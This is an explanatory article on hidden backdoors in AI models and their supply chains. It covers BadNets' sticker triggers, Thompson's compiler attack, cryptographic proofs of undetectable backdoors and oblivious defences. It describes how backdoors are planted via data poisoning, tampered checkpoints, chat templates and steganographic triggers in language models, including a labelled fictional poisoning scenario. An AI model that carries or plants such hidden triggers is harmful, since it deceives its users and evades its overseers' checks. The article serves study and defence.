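# Hidden backdoors in AI models, software and chips, and why they are hard to find

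## What a backdoor is and where one can enter an AI system

A backdoor is behaviour deliberately planted in a system that stays dormant until a condition known to its maker occurs. The input or circumstance that activates it is the trigger, and what the system then does is the payload. In ordinary computing the payload is usually access. The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an undocumented way into a computer system. A typical case is a D-Link home router whose settings page skipped the password check for any browser that identified itself with a particular string. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, breaks down that case and ten other real ones into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state that the payload opens up.

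AI systems widen the range of payloads. A backdoored image classifier may misread a road sign, and a backdoored coding assistant may write programs with security holes, without an intruder logging in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies of seven other countries, therefore defines the threat by the model's behaviour, which is abnormal when a hidden trigger is present and normal otherwise. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish such a backdoor from a secret loyalty, which is a planted disposition to covertly favour a particular person or organisation across many situations, with no single fixed trigger.

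A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and most vulnerabilities are accidents. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission called a backdoor "an intentionally designed vulnerability", a definition reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. The intention may leave no trace in the finished product. Suppose a program copies a user's input into a space too small to hold it, and an attacker can use the overflow to take control. The programmer may have written that line carelessly or been bribed to write it. Thomas and Francillon call the planted version a deniable backdoor, and they concede that technical analysis alone cannot tell it from an accident. Outside evidence sometimes can, such as a version log that records who changed which line and when. They cite a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003 as a case where such a log pointed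 to the insertion.

None of their eleven real backdoors was deniable, because each program contained an explicit test for its trigger. A neural network contains no such line of code, so planted behaviour tends to start out deniable. An investigator who finds something odd still has to show that somebody put it there.

### From web page to chip

Composer 2, which the company Cursor launched in March 2026, is a coding agent, a program that reads a code base, writes changes and runs them with little supervision. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network computes). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two further phases of training, the first to deepen the model's knowledge and the second to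 improve its results on whole coding tasks. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor accessed the model through a platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI. Nobody in these accounts alleges tampering, but this is an ordinary supply chain, and someone at every step has an opportunity to insert a backdoor.

An AI model's training begins with text and code from the web. Anyone who can publish a page or a public code repository can place material where a developer's crawler may collect it. Data poisoning means doing this so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional example set in 2028. Foreign operatives break into an AI company, study how it filters its data, and flood public repositories with code that passes the filters. The finished agent then writes exploitable bugs only when it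 detects signs of an American software project, and rarely enough to stay within the normal error rate. The company takes nine months to find out. The attack requires no access to the model itself, only knowledge of the filters and a public place to post.

The next stage is pretraining, the long first round in which a language model learns to predict text. At this stage, the developer's staff, or anyone who has stolen their credentials, could alter the data, the training code or the checkpoint (the saved file of the model's weights). Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, involves more people: contractors who write model answers, raters who choose between two outputs, and engineers who design and score practice tasks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists both instruction examples and preference ratings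 as places where poisoned data can enter. Customers rarely see any of this material. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has not disclosed the data it added for the successor model, Composer 2.5.

A company that wants to build its own agent would more likely download a checkpoint from a model hub, a website where developers publish models for others to use. The uploader controls that file, as does anyone who takes over the uploader's account or the hub's servers. Backdoored checkpoints pass standard functional tests, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, because those tests do not contain the trigger. The download may also include a chat template, a small piece of code that formats the conversation for the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how an altered template changes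 the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The company may also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that suits the model to a particular use, such as writing in the company's own programming language, and whoever trained the adapter controls what those weights do.

Besides its model, an agent depends on dozens of ordinary software packages, and a maintainer, or a thief with the maintainer's password, can slip malicious code into an update. Attackers have already done this to AI packages. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, add that companies often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper machines, and that the conversion gives an attacker another chance to change what the model does. The cloud platform holds the running copy, so its operator could serve something other than the model the customer tested.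 The chip's designers, its factory and the suppliers of its built-in software could each, in principle, introduce a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to the circuit.

These data, models, software, services and hardware from other parties make up the system's supply chain. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that typically each party sees and controls only the component it manages, and no one sees the whole. Publishing a model's weights only partly helps, because the services built around the model can remain closed. It can also be hard to know which model is in use. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a joint report that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.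 Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the investigation focused on three companies, including Cursor's owner, Anysphere.

How much a party can check depends on its access. A customer who rents the agent over the internet has black-box access, which means it can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. A company that has downloaded the weights has white-box access, so it can also read every number in the network and watch the network's internal activity as it runs. White-box access does not include the data the model was trained on.

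### The sticker on the stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first brought this threat to researchers' attention with *BadNets*, a study of image classifiers. They imagined a user who pays an outside party to train a network, fixes its design in advance, and accepts the result if it scores well on images the user has kept back. Acting as the dishonest trainer, they added doctored images with false labels to the training data.

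The researchers first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as one of the triggers. They built 90 versions, each of which made the network misread one chosen digit as another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On images with a trigger, the network gave the attackers' chosen answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

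Road signs were a harder test, because signs appear at different sizes and angles. The triggers were now stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the payload was to read a stop sign as a speed limit. The three backdoored networks did so for 90 to 94 per cent of the stop signs with stickers. On clean signs their average accuracy was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for the honest network, so a user who tested only clean images would have had little reason to reject any of them. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

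Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on clean images and 61.6 per cent on images with the sticker. A Swedish network retrained from a clean American one scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. The backdoor did less damage than in the original network, but a buyer testing only on clean images would have found the backdoored network slightly more accurate than the clean one.

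The researchers also found part of the mechanism by comparing the network's internal activity on clean signs and on signs with stickers. Three groups of neurons, the network's small computing units, became active only when the sticker was there. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot make this comparison, because it requires images with the sticker.

The paper ends by examining how people obtained models at the time. The most popular repository, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models. For one of them, the downloaded file did not match its published hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a file substituted by an attacker would have caused the same mismatch.

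### Reading code and reading weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds some constants and applies a fixed function φ to the result:

output = φ(W × input + b)

Here W stands for the layer's weights and b for its constants. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them step by step so that the final outputs come closer to the right answers on the training examples. The small digit reader in *BadNets* has about 280,000 weights, and large language models have billions.

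A code reviewer has a specification of what the program should do, source code in a language designed for people to read, and meaningful differences between versions. If yesterday's login module was sound, the reviewer can concentrate on the dozen lines that changed overnight. For a model, the nearest thing to a specification is a set of examples and test scores, which leave out most possible inputs. Its weights do not divide into passages with separate purposes, since one weight may help handle a great many unrelated inputs. Subtracting one version of a model from another is easy, but a round of fine-tuning can shift nearly every weight a little, and a reviewer cannot tell from a list of a billion small shifts which behaviour changed. Banerjee and Aarne make the same contrast from the attacker's side, noting that security tools can flag a changed line of code, while poisoned data leaves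 no obvious trace in the finished model.

If reading fails, one can test. The difficulty there is a matter of counting. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is one exact sequence of five. The number of candidates is

100,000⁵ = (10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A tester who tried a million five-token triggers every second would need about 300 billion years to try them all, more than twenty times the age of the universe. If the trigger is a single token, there are only 100,000 candidates, which a tester could try in an afternoon.

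The figure is only a rough guide to the real search. It is too low in one respect, because a trigger need not be a fixed string. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists triggers based on sentence structure, meaning, a mix of languages or a comment in code. In other respects the figure is too high. Testers may meet a broad trigger, such as an American code base, by chance, and Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker might avoid such triggers for that reason. A tester with white-box access may also be able to use the network's internal activity to narrow the search. But a tester who meets the trigger still has to recognise the payload, and a single subtle bug in a generated program looks like the bugs that coding agents produce anyway.

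Ordinary software can also have too many possible triggers to guess. Nobody could have guessed the D-Link router's secret string from outside. Someone found the backdoor by taking the program apart and reading the string and, next to it, the instruction that compared it with the user's input. A neural network has no such string and instruction for a person to read.

### Thompson's compiler

Readable code can still be unsafe, because a backdoor can survive any amount of reading. Thompson (1984) showed how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He discussed the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the instructions a machine runs.

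Thompson first altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password known to him. The login program's source stayed clean, but the alteration was visible in the compiler's source, where even a casual reader would have become suspicious. So he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source code. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, the clean compiler source produced a compiler that still contained both alterations and still added the password to the login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

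Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not wholly create yourself, since the tools that process it may have been tampered with. He expected flaws to be harder to detect at lower levels of a system, and thought a well-placed one in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". A coding agent's supply chain has many such lower levels, and even a perfect method for reading the model's weights would leave all of them unchecked.

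Thompson's backdoor was missing from the source but present in the compiled program. According to thaliaarchi's notes, *Trusting Trust*, he really did run the attack inside his organisation, and someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes rely on forum comments, so this account deserves some caution. An investigator who distrusts the source can examine the machine instructions, which are tedious to read but each have a documented meaning. An investigator examining a neural network, however, can already see every multiplication and has no better level to turn to.

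### Two meanings of "opaque"

People who call neural networks opaque may mean that researchers cannot yet understand a network well enough, with current tools, to find a backdoor in it. Interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internals what it computes and why, could change that, perhaps for some kinds of backdoor long before others.

They may also mean that no efficient method could ever find the backdoor, which is a much stronger claim. A method is efficient, roughly, if its running time stays manageable as the model grows. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, provided that a stated mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Theorists have proved that such backdoors exist.

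The evidence for one claim does little to support the other. An audit that misses a planted backdoor shows that those auditors failed with those tools, but later auditors or tools may do better. A theorem also rules out detection by future tools, but only for models built the way it specifies, and only when the examiner has the access it assumes, black-box or white-box. No such theorem covered the 2017 road-sign network. Anyone with the yellow sticker could have found the neurons that revealed its backdoor, and whether someone without the sticker could have found them depends on the tools.

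## Proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps secret a way to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. It can then sell the alterations to applicants. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but none of those contains an alteration.

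Proving that the bank can't detect a backdoor requires a definition of detection. The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one takes the bank's data and returns a classifier. The dishonest one returns a classifier and a key, which lets its holder change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. A tester receives one classifier and has to say which procedure made it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester does noticeably better than guessing. Each proof therefore applies to a particular honest procedure. It may cover only testers with black-box access, or also those with white-box access.

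### A signature check beside the model

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update came from them. The signer keeps a secret signing key, which is needed to produce a signature, and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check one.

A dishonest trainer can take any finished model h and add a signature check that runs alongside it. The new model reads each input as a message w, a single bit y and a signature σ, and answers as follows:

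answer = y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

answer = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the key holder picks a one-bit answer y, signs it together with the message, and writes y and the signature into the parts of the input that matter least. If the signature is n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits. An ordinary application will practically never contain a valid signature by accident, and a tester without the signing key cannot make one, so the backdoored model agrees with h on every input the tester can try. A rival who collects many altered applications still cannot activate the backdoor on a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

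A tester who can read the model has a much better chance of finding the backdoor. The signature check is an extra piece of network with a recognisable function, much like the explicit test in the D-Link router's code. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, and they concede that a reader may be able to tell that the model is backdoored. That reader still could not use the backdoor, because the model contains the verification key but not the signing key. They also showed that some signature checks fit into a network four layers deep and look more like the result of ordinary training, but they could not prove that a reader would overlook them.

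### Random features with a secret

The white-box construction applies to a simple kind of network based on random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. It turns an input x into a list of features,

Φ(x) = cos(2π(Gx + b))

and answers yes or no according to the sign of w · Φ(x), a weighted sum of those features. The entries of the matrix G are random numbers that follow the bell curve, and the offsets b are random too. Training leaves both alone and sets only the weights w.

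A dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer first picks a secret vector s, then draws each row of G so that its product with s lies very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. The rest of the training is honest. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds s to the input. This adds a half-integer to the number inside the bracket for every feature. A cosine repeats after each whole turn and changes sign after half a turn, so for a row g and any whole number k,

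cos(2π(g · x + b + k + ½)) = −cos(2π(g · x + b))

Every feature changes sign, the weighted sum changes sign with them, and so does the answer.

In a toy version, an application consists of two numbers, x = (0.5, 0.25), the secret is s = (1, 1), and the network has three features with weights w = (1, −1, 2).

| Row of G | Offset b | Row × s | Bracket for x | Feature for x | Bracket for x + s | Feature for x + s |
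|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.309 | 0.80 | 0.309 |
| (−0.7, −0.8) | 0.65 | −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.809 | −1.40 | −0.809 |
| (1.1, 1.4) | 0.30 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 0.309 | 3.70 | −0.309 |

The original application scores −0.309 − 0.809 + 0.618 = −0.5, so the model refuses the loan. After the key holder adds s, the score is 0.309 + 0.809 − 0.618 = +0.5, and the model approves it. The method works for any weights, and therefore for any training data.

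In the real construction, the products are only close to half-integers. The features therefore flip almost exactly, so the proof requires that the original score not be too near zero. The secret also changes only some of the input's coordinates. With one permitted choice of settings, it changes at most 100 numbers in an input of 10,000.

### Why the secret is hard to find

Anyone who reads the toy network can find its secret, because the two numbers in every row of G add up to a half-integer. The proof depends on the secret becoming very hard to find as the number of dimensions grows.

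Each row of G can be plotted as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the input. Rows chosen honestly form a round cloud, densest in the middle. Rows chosen to plant a backdoor form nearly the same cloud, but cut into thin parallel layers that cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Measured along the secret direction, the points fall into evenly spaced bands, but the cloud looks round from almost any other direction. A plot would reveal the layers in two dimensions, but in several hundred there are far too many directions to try, and a small random error in each row blurs the layers.

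Telling the two clouds apart is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that anyone who could solve this problem efficiently could also use a quantum computer to find short vectors in lattices efficiently. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding a short vector means finding a grid point close to the origin, given an unhelpful description of the grid. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies heavily on this task being hard. The two training procedures of Goldwasser and colleagues differ only in how they draw the rows of G, so a detector that picked out the backdoored networks would also tell the clouds apart.

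The tester in this theorem may see every weight, the training data and even the random numbers that went into the network. Proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would not help the tester unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. However, the theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard, which is unproven. It also describes what happens as the dimension grows, and does not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable at any particular size. Once the key holder has used the backdoor, anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can recover the secret s by subtracting the first version from the second.

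A network can be opaque because training left it tangled or because a hard mathematical problem hides something in it. This network is opaque only in the second sense. An inspector knows what every number in G is for and how it should have been produced, and can work out each answer step by step. Better interpretability tools would not reveal s, because finding it would still require solving the mathematical problem.

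### The Fourier backdoor in ordinary code

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, showed that the attack doesn't need specialist cryptographic software by building it with numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work. In their main test, the network had 1,200 features, each input had 64 numbers, and adding the secret altered ten of them. The backdoored network answered 68.8 per cent of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for a network without the backdoor. Adding the secret changed 86.9 per cent of the backdoored network's answers. This rose to at least 99.8 per cent when they drew rows whose products with the secret lay closer to half-integers.

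They then ran six statistical tests, three on the numbers in G and three on the model's outputs, and none found a significant difference between the backdoored network and a clean one. This is limited evidence because the tests check general properties, such as whether the numbers follow a bell curve, and none attacks the lattice problem. The tests also found no significant difference between two clean networks, which suggests that they seldom raise false alarms but doesn't show whether they would detect a real secret. Collins and colleagues warn that the sizes they tested, at most 128 input numbers with a secret involving 40 of them, have no established cryptographic meaning.

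They also point out that using the backdoor could expose the attacker. The key holder adds the same vector every time, so a stored log of inputs could show the same change recurring across unrelated cases. The proof does not cover such traces because it concerns only the model as delivered.

### Obfuscated networks and pretrained classifiers

The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be hidden from someone who reads the network, whatever the network's design. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way to do this for networks that their makers scramble before release. Program obfuscation makes a program's code unintelligible without changing what the program does, and a company might use it to protect its methods or its training data. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation,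 which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell their scrambled versions apart.

An honest company trains a network, converts it into a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest company adds its backdoor to the circuit just before the obfuscation. Proving that this backdoor is undetectable is difficult because the obfuscation guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, and a backdoored program behaves differently when the trigger appears.

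Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem with a stored number that works as a lock. If the number is truly random, almost certainly no input opens the lock, so the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one and the obfuscation hides the lock. If the number instead comes from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a longer string that looks random, the seed opens the lock. Nobody can efficiently tell this number from a truly random one, so someone inspecting the network cannot distinguish a clean network from one with a working lock. A signature check, as in the 2022 construction, stops observers from reusing a trigger they have seen.

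The lock can hide any behaviour that a circuit can compute. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues propose using steganography to hide the trigger in ordinary-looking text. When the trigger appears, the system would switch from an honest model to a malicious one. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to put undetectable backdoors in the kind of image classifiers that people download. Both build on another construction from 2022, for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It makes the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is a form of the sparse principal component problem, which theorists also believe is hard.

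In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take a trained classifier, add a sparse signal of this kind to its last layers and hide the signal with random noise. Because nobody knows what distribution the weights of an honestly trained network should follow, they compare the backdoored network with a copy that has the noise but no signal, and prove that telling the two apart is as hard as the sparse problem. They justify this comparison by arguing that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original if the original separates its classes clearly enough, so any sound detector must accept it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of images, depending on the network design. Accuracy on clean images was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points lower than the original's, which a buyer who knew the original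 score might notice.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training would not naturally produce the noisy copy. This matters in practice because a model hub could treat unexplained noise in a copy of a well-known model as suspicious. It would then catch the backdoored copy along with any harmless noisy one, which honest publishers have little reason to upload.

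Their own construction amplifies a direction that the network has already learned, such as the one that separates two types of blood cell. A backdoored ResNet18, a widely used image network, misclassified 96 per cent of basophils as eosinophils when the images contained the trigger. An untouched network misclassified 19 per cent of the same images this way. The backdoor added little for other pairs. An untouched Vision Transformer, a newer design, already classified 91 per cent of car images with the trigger as trucks, and the backdoor raised this to 95 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by between zero and nine percentage points.

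Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. The secret direction in their networks is not random, so a determined inspector could estimate it. They also assume that the inspector cannot train a clean network for comparison.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot expose

The proofs described so far do not hold against a tester with unlimited time, who could search for the secret. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) removed that weakness. Its backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning the distributions of backdoored and clean networks are so similar that any method, however slow, can tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing.

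This backdoor is also unusual because it makes the network represent two clearly different inputs almost identically, whereas the backdoors above change the answer for a slightly altered input. Embedding networks turn an image or a text into a list of numbers so that other software can compare it with other items. The key holder could use the backdoor to produce false matches in those comparisons.

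The proof covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random bell-curve numbers, which compresses n numbers into a much smaller number m. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers keep distances roughly intact. They may neither magnify small differences nor erase large ones beyond a set factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

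To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws the rows of A so that the product of each row with z is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The first layer therefore gives nearly the same output for x and for x + z, and the later layers cannot amplify the difference much. After A is drawn, everything proceeds as in honest training.

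Such a secret is worth having only if outsiders cannot do as well without it. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call backdoor strength. Let the gap be the distance between the network's outputs for two different inputs. Then

backdoor strength = smallest gap an efficient outsider can find ÷ largest gap the key holder gets

A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder a power that no efficient outsider has.

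Their main result, Theorem 7, applies to every efficient training procedure that meets the three constraints. A dishonest trainer can modify the procedure so that it also yields a key z, with two guarantees. The first is that the honest and the backdoored distributions of networks, with every weight included, differ by at most about √(m/n). The second is that the backdoor strength is at least about

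2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × β)

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. Both expressions leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee about detection needs no unproved assumption, while the one about strength relies on the hardness of lattice problems.

If n = 10,000 and m = 100, and we ignore the missing factors, √(m/n) is 0.1. A tester given a network with a 50 per cent chance of being backdoored could then judge correctly at most 55 per cent of the time. 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30, while √(nm) is 1,000, so the backdoor is very strong unless the later layers severely distort distances.

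Examining the weights cannot settle whether someone planted such a backdoor, because honestly trained networks also contain vectors like z. There are 2^n possible vectors of +1s and −1s, so many that a random matrix of this shape almost always has some whose product with every row is tiny. Honest and dishonest trainers end up with nearly the same range of matrices, but the dishonest trainer knows such a vector, having chosen z first, while the honest trainer has no efficient way to find one. Even if an investigator found one after a very long search, that would not show that anyone had planted it.

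The two procedures differ slightly because the dishonest one favours matrices with more of these vectors, which makes the sum of squared weights marginally smaller. A quick test can use this to tell the procedures apart with an advantage of order √(m/n), and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. The trainer can show that the dishonest procedure was used by revealing z, because nobody else could have found z efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to prove that they trained a model.

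Bogdanov and colleagues ran small experiments, some of which go beyond what the theorem covers. They planted vectors in matrices that compressed 100 numbers into 10, 20 or 30. The planted vectors gave outputs around 10^−10, while the best result from three other search methods was between 0.03 and 0.13. At these matrix sizes, however, a planted vector with outputs that small is statistically detectable, and the researchers can only suggest that efficient tests would still miss it. They also trained an embedding network on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee much.

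The Fourier backdoor of 2022 is undetectable under the lattice assumption, but its owner gains little from it. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the need for a secret key as one thing that sets their backdoor apart from natural weak spots, which anyone may exploit. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that its backdoor strength is below one, which means that an outsider can efficiently do as well as the key holder or better. In the implementation by Collins and colleagues, for example, adding a random false key changed 49 per cent of the answers. At that rate, an outsider who could query the model would need about two attempts to change a given answer.

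### How far the proofs reach

The constructions differ in the networks they cover, in what the key holder can do and in the tester they defeat.

| Construction | Networks covered | What the key holder can do | Tester it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Choose the answer | Efficient, with queries only |
| Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer, with random features | Reverse a yes-or-no answer | Efficient, with all the weights |
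| Obfuscated circuit (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks obfuscated before release | Switch to another behaviour | Efficient, with all the weights |
| Sparse signal (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Force a chosen label | Efficient, with all the weights, if the noisy copy counts as clean |
| Learned direction (Eggen and colleagues) | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer classifiers | Turn one chosen class into another | None proved |
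| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet three constraints | Make different inputs look alike | Any, apart from a small advantage |

A language model that runs a hostile command when it meets a trigger fits none of these rows well. The obfuscated circuit has the closest payload, since it could switch to a malicious model. But the theorem compares it with an honest network that has also been obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that even the honest networks must then contain obfuscated circuits, and that the method is still far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem therefore does not cover the case of a customer who downloads an ordinary language model.

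The statistical result is further from applying to language models. A language model's first layer is normally trained, which violates the first constraint. The proof does not cover ordinary image classifiers either. A network that sorts clothing into ten types has to reduce its output to ten numbers, which erases differences that the second constraint requires it to keep. Also, the backdoor only makes the model confuse two inputs, and gives the attacker no way to make it write or do something of their choosing.

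The signature construction is more relevant to a customer who rents an agent over the internet. The operator would not need to build the check into the network, because ordinary software around the model could verify the signature and hand control to a different program. Queries alone would never reveal the backdoor. The trigger would be hard to deliver, however, because a signature is a long, random-looking string. An attacker could hide it in the insignificant digits of a loan application, but a written prompt has no such digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues used steganography.

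Work on language models has so far produced backdoors that are hard to trigger but not fully undetectable. Eggen and colleagues cite a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the design behind most language models. No outsider can trigger that backdoor with a feasible amount of computation, even with access to the model's weights. A tester therefore cannot observe the payload, but someone inspecting the weights may still be able to tell that the model has been tampered with.

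Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is right in the sense that no efficient detector can succeed on every network an attacker might build. However, they expect an attacker to leave traces when using data poisoning, the method researchers have studied most. They point to existing techniques that look for the statistical marks of poisoned examples, and judge that a backdoor planted this way would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

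## Proofs about defending without finding the backdoor

A defence can remove a backdoor even when no efficient detector can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. It can give every model the same treatment, which removes a backdoor if there is one and does little harm if there is not. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues holds even against unlimited computing power, but it only rules out telling clean and backdoored networks apart, not this kind of defence.

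The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues already contained a defence of this type, a way to "immunize" a model while it is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that it works only for models that meet a smoothness condition, and that it resembles randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider smoothing a weak defence against a deliberate backdoor. An attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the answers for everything close to it while barely reducing the model's overall accuracy, so the altered copies get wrong answers too. Their own method runs the model on inputs from the whole range.

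### Answering one question with random others

The method relies on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A problem has this property if the answer to any one question can be worked out from the answers to random questions. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong results for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program work out

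(x + u) + (y − u)

in three steps. Each step has about a 15 per cent chance of going wrong, so all three are right at least 55 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct. At no point does the user look for the program's errors.

A similar trick works on a model if the true answers follow a linear function, such as a credit score that multiplies each number in an application by a fixed weight and adds the results. A linear score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so the scores at two points on that line determine the score at any third.

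Suppose an application consists of two numbers between 0 and 12, and the true score of (a, b) is 2a + 3b. The application (1, 1) should score 5, but the supplier has planted a backdoor that gives it 50. The supplier has also corrupted the scores of (3, 4) and (6, 2), which should both be 18. To estimate the score of (1, 1) without querying the model there, the bank draws five lines through that point. On each line, it queries the model at one point and at another twice as far from (1, 1). Its estimate from each line is twice the nearer score minus the farther one.

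| Nearer point | Model's score | Farther point | Model's score | Estimate for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 13 | (3, 5) | 21 | 5 |
| (4, 2) | 14 | (7, 3) | 23 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 40 (corrupted) | (5, 7) | 31 | 49 |
| (6, 2) | 2 (corrupted) | (11, 3) | 31 | −27 |
| (3, 2) | 12 | (5, 3) | 19 | 5 |

The median estimate is 5, the true score. The bank never learns which inputs the supplier corrupted, or whether there were any.

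In the real construction, each point, taken by itself, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of inputs, because a supplier who has to deliver an accurate model can corrupt only a small part of that range. Spacing the points evenly along the line does not achieve this when an input has many numbers. If the inputs fill a ball in n dimensions with the targeted input at the centre, half of the evenly spaced points fall within half the radius. That inner region holds only 1/2ⁿ of the volume, which is less than 0.1 per cent in ten dimensions, so a supplier could corrupt all of it with almost no loss of accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore use a sampling rule that favours points far from the target.

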